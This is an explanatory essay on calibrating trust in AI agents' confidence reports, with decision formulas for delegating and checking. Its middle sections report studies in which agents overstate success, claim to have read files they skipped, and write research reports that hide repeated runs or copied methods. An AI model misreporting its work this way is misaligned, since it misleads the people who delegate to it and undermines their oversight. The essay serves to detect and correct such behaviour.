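# How People Who Delegate to AI Agents Should Discount the Agents' Stated Confidence

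## What is a confidence report, and what would make it worth using?

AI agents use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Suppose a software engineer must decide whether to have an agent fix a bug in a login service. She asks how likely the fix is to succeed, is told 72%, and goes ahead. The estimate is 78% partway through the work and 92% once the patch is finished. She then asks for a more critical review that looks for bugs in the patch, and the estimate drops to 85%, but the patch fails.

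*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case. The engineer is the delegator, the person who decides whether to give an agent a task and whether to check the result. The four percentages are confidence reports, which are anything an agent says about how likely its work is to be right. In this study, the estimates came from separate agents built on the same model as the agent doing the repair.

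### Kinds of report

Reports made at different times rest on different evidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, an agent estimating before the work could read the task and the code but could not run anything. Estimates during the work came after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the agent's steps, and an agent estimating afterwards could inspect the finished patch. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, points out that an expectation formed at the start of a long task can quickly become invalid as conditions change and errors accumulate.

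A report made during the work also needs a clear target. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines that target as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. This suits the delegator, who cares about the outcome. The probability that the latest step was correct would be harder to define, because a long task usually has many valid routes and "the correct step" therefore has no firm meaning.

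Reports also differ in form. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish numbers ("I'm 70% sure") from verbal hedges ("I'm not sure"). Some products use other signals instead. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the company's coding agent, Devin, shows a green, yellow or red mark at the start of a session, after it makes a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code.

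Language models also assign internal probabilities to the words they produce, and researchers often use these to measure confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the internal probabilities can be accurate when the stated ones are not, or the reverse. Delegators see only the text, so good test results for a model's internal probabilities don't show that its stated confidence is reliable.

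A plain claim that the task is done is also a confidence report, and an extreme one, because it allows no chance of failure. It usually appears in a work report, the agent's account of what it did and what it established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it reported, but its claim about the effect was false, because the new routine discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

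A work report can also be false about the work itself. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared each agent's final response with the record of what it had opened. They call it overclaiming when an agent skips files but claims a full review, omission when it doesn't mention the gap, and admission when it discloses the gap. They classify responses without regard to whether the review's conclusions were right. But a delegator treats "I read every file" as evidence that the conclusions are sound. If the agent skipped files, she lacks that evidence even when the conclusions happen to be right.

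### The delegation choice and the adoption choice

The engineer makes a delegation choice, whether to let the agent act, before seeing any output, and an adoption choice, whether to accept the output, after seeing it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed the same people making both choices at trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On quick-fire questions, a team could either mute its AI teammates or let them answer and risk a penalty. On bonus questions, the team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

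One AI teammate interrupted a quick-fire question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. A muted AI could no longer answer on its own, but it still offered suggestions on the bonus questions, so the team could keep using its knowledge. A delegator can similarly let an agent propose changes to a live system but decide herself whether to apply them.

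Each choice can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting an agent's work when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or redoing it when it is right. In one bonus question, the humans had correctly answered nitrogen. One AI suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other suggested nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen. Switching to carbon would have been over-reliance. A team that had started with carbon and kept it despite the correct suggestion would have shown under-reliance.

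*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) extends overreliance to delegation, where it means handing over a task that one should have kept. This is harder to score than accepting a wrong answer, because one outcome doesn't show whether the decision was good. An engineer who delegates a task with a 90% chance of success may have chosen well even if it fails, while accepting a patch with a 50% chance of working without reading it is a bad choice even if the patch works. Judging a delegator's habits therefore takes a run of decisions. Counting how often people go along with an AI isn't enough either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that such a count leaves out whether they were right beforehand and how the advice affected their answers.

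### Calibration and discrimination

A report can be good in two quite separate respects. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and success rate, the share of tasks of a given kind that the agent completes correctly. An agent is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{reported confidence} = p) = p.$$

When reports are calibrated, 80% of the tasks reported at 80% succeed. Calibration can only be judged across many reports, so the engineer's failed patch doesn't show that 92% was wrong. Eight in a hundred such patches should fail. Results across many patches can show that the estimates are wrong. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the average estimate for one model's finished patches was 73%, but 35% of them worked.

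Discrimination is how well the reports separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail, regardless of how high the reports are on average. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean (2026) give an extreme example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. Someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one is very overconfident, but the reports still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

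An example with ten tasks shows the difference between being calibrated and being able to tell successes from failures. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten bug fixes and each gets six right. Agent A reports 60% confidence every time. Agent B reports 95% on the six patches that work and 90% on the four that don't. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an engineer decide which patches to inspect. Agent B is overconfident, with an average report of 93% against a success rate of 60%, but an engineer who had noticed the pattern could catch all four bad patches by inspecting only those reported at 90%.

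Researchers summarise these properties with one graph and three numbers. The graph, called a calibration curve, plots the share of tasks that succeeded against the confidence stated for them. A perfectly calibrated agent's curve lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's curve falls below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the reports into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of tasks in it:

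$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The result depends on how the confidence levels are binned. Agent B scores 0.39 if 90% and 95% are in separate bins and 0.33 if they share one.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out that the score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score does not show which of them is lacking.

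AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn success has higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every success has higher confidence than every failure.

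| | Reports on the six successes | Reports on the four failures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Agent B, corrected | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### What the reader can repair

Before correction, Agent A beats Agent B on two of the three measures. Once the engineer reads "95%" as "will work" and "90%" as "will fail", Agent B's reports are flawless. Such a correction, from a stated confidence to an estimated probability of success, is a discount. A discount can't improve Agent A's reports, because all ten patches have the same stated confidence of "60%". Any number the engineer substitutes would also be the same for all ten, so she still couldn't tell the four bad patches from the good ones. In practice, she would need far more than ten past tasks to trust a discount, and it would have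 to keep holding for new tasks.

The same thing happens with real agents. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, to one model's estimates for finished patches. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, and Platt scaling could not change it because it kept the estimates in the same order. The corrected estimates are well calibrated, but an engineer can learn little from them beyond the fact that this agent fixes about a third of such bugs.

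Some confidence reports give no information about whether a task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed about finished tasks with the actual state of the database. In one set of tests, agents closed each task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, so Advani left them out of the analysis. When an agent always reports "success", a delegator's best estimate of the chance that a given task succeeded is the agent's overall success rate, which she has to learn from somewhere else.

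In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) directly measured how much discrimination helps a human reader. Their 110 participants watched moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Final human accuracy was 67% with the AI whose AUROC was 0.5, and it rose through 69% and 73% to 78% with the AI at 0.99. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but also had an AUROC of 0.99, and its users reached 78% as well. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, which is feedback few delegators get.

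Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take nearly the opposite view. They consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems, because an agent can inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same score, even if the confidences no longer match how often it is right. Li and Steyvers argue that calibration can often be fixed afterwards, whereas better discrimination usually requires changing the model. Which property matters more depends largely on who is using the report. A team with a year of records on one agent should care most about discrimination, because it can work out its own discount. Someone using an agent for the first time needs calibration more, since they have to treat a stated 90% as roughly a 90% chance of being right.

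Published figures often describe only one of the two. Cognition found that Devin's green sessions were twice as likely as its red ones to end in a merged code change. The colours therefore carry information, but the ratio doesn't give the actual merge rates. They could be 80% and 40%, or 20% and 10%, and a sensible delegator would treat an agent with the first pair of rates very differently from one with the second. A high AUROC also needs careful reading, because over a mixed set of tasks an agent can get one just by giving lower numbers to plainly hard tasks, which the engineer may have been able to spot herself.

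### The three decisions at stake

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a worker three options for a task. She can do it herself. She can delegate it, check the result, and redo by hand whatever she finds to be wrong. Or she can delegate it without checking, which means deciding in advance to use the result. Checking takes effort and catches only some of the errors, and in the model each additional unit of effort catches fewer than the last.

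Whether the engineer should delegate a kind of task at all depends mainly on the agent's success rate, weighed against her own success rate, the effort of checking and redoing work, and the harm a missed error would do. She can get the agent's rate from a calibrated report, or from an uncalibrated one with the right discount. To decide which results to check, she needs discrimination. If a check takes an hour, she can spend ten hours checking Agent A's patches or none, because she has no reason to treat any patch differently from the rest. With Agent B and the right discount, she spends four hours and finds all four failures.

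## How accurate are AI agents' reports about their own work?

To discount an agent's confidence, a delegator needs to know how much the agent overestimates its success rate and whether its estimates are higher for the tasks that succeed. Kaddour and colleagues measured both on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. The table shows the average estimate of success at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

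| Model | Success rate | Before the work | Three quarters through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All but one of these averages are above the model's success rate, most of them by 25 points or more. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with a task's difficulty. The models were overconfident about failed tasks far more often than they were underconfident about successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

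Someone delegating to these agents who knew each model's success rate would have done better to use that rate and ignore the model's own estimates. Assuming a 35% chance of success for every GPT-5.2-Codex patch gives a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while the model's own estimates for finished patches scored 0.40. For Gemini 3 Pro, using the success rate gives 0.17, compared with 0.65 for the model's estimates.

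The AUROC values are all close to 0.5, the value expected from random numbers. For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than estimates of the finished patch, even though the agent had less to go on. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern suggestive. It is weak evidence because the confidence intervals are wide (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards), and three models would all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

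If the pattern is real, a plausible patch may reassure the agent that reviews it. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in another program and the agent had no reference to check. The reviewing agent judged that the finished patch's logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

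### Doubt partway through the work

Agents usually became less confident as they worked. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of the work, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%, which was below its success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%.

In these tests, falling confidence was a poor reason to stop an agent early. The average confidence on tasks that would succeed stayed within five points of the average on tasks that would fail. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell further on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points), so a rule of stopping after a large drop would have tended to stop runs that were going to succeed.

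Gemini 3 Pro is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. But Gemini solved only 22 of the 100 tasks, and with so few successes, an AUROC of 0.64 could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to search for bugs and then estimate the chance of success, instead of asking it whether the finished patch was correct. One patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online catalogue, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had judged the one-line addition sensible and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25%, after finding that a later step would still drop the identifier from the results.

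The bug hunt lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points, bringing them closer to the success rates, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Whether it is worth the extra money depends on whether the estimates fell more on bad patches, which would improve discrimination, or equally on all patches.

After the bug hunt, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that didn't, so the hunt lowered its confidence without helping it tell good patches from bad. Platt scaling lowered the estimates much more accurately, leaving a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones (p = 0.18), and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8 (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant, though the bug hunt may have helped these two models tell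 good patches from bad.

Rescaling an agent's estimates requires a record of past estimates and outcomes, but a new user can ask an agent to look for bugs right away. The user should still not take the lower estimate that results at face value, because GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after looking for bugs averaged 61% for patches that worked 35% of the time.

Asking several models didn't help much either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. An engineer who treated agreement as confirmation would have been wrong more often than right in both cases.

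Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work, using a smaller set of 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex did, rating its own patches at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%. Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% against 72%. All four averages were too high, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

### A newer model on open mathematical problems

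These figures date from February 2026, and all three models have had several successors since. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on much harder work. In August 2026 the researchers asked it to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks attempting them all, with web access and several copies working in parallel.

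Khaitan and colleagues were left with 87 open research problems after removing those that had already been solved or had no clear statement. The model's average estimate of its chance of solving each was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the estimates would have badly misled someone who planned around 54.

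The estimates did help rank the problems. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems that it rated below 70%, and 6 of the 26 that it rated at 70% or more. The AUROC was 0.71, higher than any in the table above. But because the model solved only nine problems, the AUROC is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 by a standard approximation. Some of the problems were also so closely related that one argument solved two or three of them. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve.

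The way the model chose the problems probably made the overconfidence worse. It kept only those that it rated at 50% or more, so it was more likely to keep problems whose chances it had overestimated. The same thing can happen when a delegator asks an agent to pick out the tasks it can handle, because the agent will tend to pick the ones whose chances it overestimates most.

Khaitan and colleagues also report that the estimates went wrong because the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full solution. The only problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it never managed to prove.

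### False statements in work reports

A work report usually gives no probability, but its claims can still be false. Yang and colleagues looked for such claims in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. They obtained 435 work reports from 500 randomly sampled sessions and compared them with the records of what the agents had done. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because it had not been tested.

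By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because the records didn't have enough information to verify or refute every claim.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of 339 claims. A user had challenged each of these, and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted them into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one:

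| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

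Many of these reports included true statements about real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In both cases, a delegator who asked whether the tests passed would get a truthful yes, so it would be more useful to ask what the tests covered.

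The category shares describe errors that users noticed. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why something broke, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors in the 162 unfaithful reports than of the errors users noticed.

Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time users spent reading, testing and typing. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions.

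Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the agent's records. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The baseline caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right.

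In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, which the baseline missed. The results suggest that current models can find many false claims if they are given the full records and told what to look for. However, the results may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's accuracy, since Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations could share some of its errors.

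### How often developers catch false reports

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection of 20,574 real coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its actions, and kept the 16,118 that the conversations clearly supported. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that an upload or a test had succeeded when it had not.

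That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false. The count leaves out cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the problem without mentioning it. The developers had also all chosen to make their logs public, which makes them early adopters rather than typical users. Yang and colleagues checked reports whether or not anyone had complained, so their 37% is a better guide to frequency, though it has limits too. In the version of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues used, the sessions ran from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses whose model was known.

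From February 2025 to April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes. Over the same period, developers objected less often overall, so the share could grow without false reports becoming more common. Tang and colleagues also found no statistically significant rise when they looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line. They suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting, but they can't test this with their data.

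Agents rarely correct their mistakes unprompted. In the 1,504 episodes of all kinds where Tang and colleagues could see a resolution, the agent corrected itself before any objection only 3% of the time. A delegator who waits for an agent to retract a false claim will usually not get a retraction.

### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues tested whether newer models had read the files that a review required. The 12 models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The tasks ranged from planning a software team's work to a security audit, and the files for each task were short enough for a model to handle all at once. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it.

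Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. They explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a fifth.

A delegator sees only the report, so she needs to know how often a review with no admitted gap was complete. Agents admitted no gap in 988 of the 1,140 reviews, and they had read something from every file in 366 of those 988, or 37%. The figure was 54% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the twelve models, and 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was 0 out of 34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model refused three of the five tasks and so had fewer chances.

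The models also misled users in different ways when they left files unread. Grok 4.6 usually didn't mention those files, while Claude Fable 5 usually claimed that it had read everything. Users therefore have to look for omissions in Grok 4.6's reports and doubt explicit statements in Fable 5's.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. When the researchers told agents to split the work among helper agents, the agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

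### Research write-ups that leave things out

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a new method for training AI models. They were meant to match a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

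The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 privately described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out. Both models described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective, but the methods did little and drew heavily on earlier work.

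Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training, so their results are weaker evidence about their ability to invent. Their reports had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra based its entry on a partial copy of the human method, but its report didn't disclose the copying. Fable 5.1's report presented one change as its main innovation, although that change had contributed little to its score.

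This was a single research task with a few attempts, so it can't show how often such write-ups mislead. But it does show that checking a report one claim at a time can fail, because every sentence may be accurate and the reader may still wrongly conclude that the method works. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

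### How much models differ

Some models are much more likely than others to guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the company takes the questions that the model didn't answer correctly and finds the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer.

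In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A difference of this size changes how likely an answer is to be right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 11%, it would give about 5 wrong answers for every 58 right ones, so more than 90% of its answers would be right. An equally knowledgeable model with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 25 wrong answers for every 58 right ones, so only 70% would be right.

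Recalling facts without tools is very different from fixing a login service, so these rates can't serve as discounts for agents' work reports. But they do give delegators reason not to apply one model's discount to another. Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, while Google's Gemini 4 models guess the least on factual questions. The tests are too different to show that Google fixed the problem, but a delegator who still judged Google's models by the February results could be badly wrong. Newer versions don't always guess less, either. The rate rose from 4% to 11% between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

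## How should a stated confidence be turned into a decision to delegate?

Suppose an agent offers to repair an engineer's login service and reports a 90% chance of success. To decide whether to delegate, she needs to know the minimum chance of success that would make delegating worthwhile, which depends on the costs of the job, and the actual chance of success when the agent reports 90%, which depends on the agent's record. She can work out each with a little algebra.

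### What each choice is worth

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model the choice between doing a task and delegating it. A completed task is worth $r$ to the user. Doing it herself costs her effort $e$ and always works. Delegating costs $c$ and works with probability $p$. She gets $r-e$ from doing the task and $pr-c$ on average from delegating it, so she should delegate if

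$$p > 1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

Their user can't check the agent's work. Suppose instead the engineer can, at a cost of $v$, and that her check finds every failed task, which she then redoes by hand. She pays $c$ and $v$ on every task, but $e$ only on the share $1-p$ that fail. The last column of the table uses $r=100$, $e=40$, $c=10$ and $v=10$.

| Choice | Average payoff | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
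| Do the task herself | $r-e$ | $60$ |
| Delegate without checking | $pr-c$ | $100p-10$ |
| Delegate, check and redo failures | $r-c-v-(1-p)e$ | $40+40p$ |

Delegating with a check beats doing the task herself when the effort she expects to save, $pe$, exceeds what delegating and checking take, $c+v$. So $p$ must exceed $(c+v)/e$, which is 0.50 here. A check saves her $r-e$ on each failed task, so she should stop checking when the expected saving, $(1-p)(r-e)$, is less than $v$. This happens when $p$ exceeds $1-v/(r-e)$, which is 0.83 here.

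The engineer should therefore do the task herself if the chance of success is below 50%, delegate and check if it is between 50% and 83%, and delegate without checking if it is higher. If she could not check, the formula of Arghal and colleagues would give her a single cut-off of 70%. At 70%, delegating with a check is worth 68, and the other two choices are worth 60 each. If a check cost more than 18, delegating with a check would never be her best choice.

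An unnoticed failure could lose the engineer more than the value of the task, which is the only loss counted so far. For example, a broken login service could also lock out customers. If this further loss is $L$, the cut-off for skipping the check rises to $1-v/(r+L-e)$. With $L=100$ it is 0.94, so she should skip the check only if the agent fails on fewer than about one task in 16. The cut-off for delegating with a check stays at 0.50, because a perfect check catches every failure.

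The engineer may fail too, which makes delegating more attractive. If she succeeds only 90% of the time, the original cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.83 fall to 0.40 and 0.80.

Real checks also miss some failures. If hers catches 80% of them, checking is worthwhile only between 0.62 and 0.79. Some checks catch far fewer. Huang and colleagues estimate that one clinician caught only about 9% of an AI's errors. Their estimate comes from 38 chest X-ray cases, where success meant agreeing with experts about all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded on 17 cases, the AI alone on 14, and the clinician with the AI's output on 15. The sample is small and the standard strict, but a check that weak would never be worthwhile at the engineer's costs, because it would gain her about 6 on each failed task and cost 10 on every task.

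### What a stated confidence is worth

To compare a stated 90% with these cut-offs, the engineer has to discount it. Subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't work well, because taking 40 points off a stated 30% leaves less than nothing. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, so a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds, written $\text{logit}(p)$, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. If the agent states a confidence of $s$, the discount is a straight line:

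$$\text{logit}(p) = b + w\cdot\text{logit}(s).$$

The intercept $b$ is the log-odds of success when the agent states 50%, and lowering it lowers every estimate. The slope $w$ sets how much a difference between two reports should change the estimate. With $b=0$ and $w=1$, the engineer uses the agent's stated confidence unchanged. If $w$ is between 0 and 1, the reports are more spread out than the real chances of success.

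Medical statisticians use the same two numbers to judge predictions of illness. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for predicting blocked heart arteries that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 new patients. Its estimates were too far from the average, both above and below it.

Platt scaling, the standard correction that Kaddour and colleagues applied to coding agents, has this form when applied to log-odds, as in Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Applying it directly to the stated percentages is a mistake. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes the common criticism that Platt scaling can't keep a perfectly calibrated model calibrated. When applied to log-odds, it leaves such a model unchanged if $b=0$ and $w=1$.

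As an invented example, suppose an agent's record gives $b=-1.6$ and $w=0.6$. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, and subtracting 1.6 leaves −0.28, which corresponds to a 43% chance of success.

| Stated confidence | Estimated chance of success | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | Do the task herself |
| 90% | 43% | Do the task herself |
| 95% | 54% | Delegate and check |
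| 99% | 76% | Delegate and check |
| 99.9% | 93% | Delegate without checking |

An engineer who took the stated 90% at face value would skip the check, because 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.83. She would expect a payoff of 80 but get 33 on average, 27 less than if she had done the work herself.

She can also run the formula backwards and find how high a report has to be:

$$\text{logit}(s) = \frac{\text{logit}(p)-b}{w}.$$

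The engineer should delegate to this agent with a check only when it reports more than about 93.5% confidence, and without a check only when it reports more than 99.5%. If an undetected failure costs a further 100, the threshold for skipping the check rises to 99.92%, which an agent that rounds to whole percentages could exceed only by reporting 100%. The engineer would also need to have seen many reports near the top of the scale before relying on the difference between 99% and 99.9%. In practice, she should check everything she delegates to this agent.

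If $w$ is zero, the stated confidence drops out of the formula, and $p$ is the same whether the agent reports 50% or 99%. The best-fitting $b$ is then the log-odds of the agent's success rate, so the engineer should ignore the reports and compare the success rate with her cut-offs. If the agent succeeds on 35% of such tasks, she should do them all herself. If it succeeds on 60%, she should delegate them all and check each one. The coding agents described earlier, whose reports barely separated good patches from bad ones, come close to this case.

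Temperature scaling adjusts only the slope and fixes $b$ at zero. Shen proves that it can't bring a report from above 50% to below 50%, so it can't fully correct an agent that always reports more than 50% and usually fails. One small model in Shen's tests, Gemma3-1B, got 25.5% of a set of science questions right. Its calibration error was 0.69 before correction, 0.26 after temperature scaling and 0.03 after Platt scaling.

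### Estimating the discount from past outcomes

To estimate $b$ and $w$, the engineer needs a log of past tasks. For each one she records the agent and its version, the kind of task, the stated confidence and whether the result worked. She should keep estimates made before the work apart from estimates of finished work, because they need separate discounts. She then runs a logistic regression, which any statistics package can do. It finds the $b$ and $w$ that minimise

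$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $p_i$ is the discounted estimate. The penalty is largest for estimates that were confidently wrong. A report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so she has to cap it, for example at 99.9%, and use the same cap when she applies the discount.

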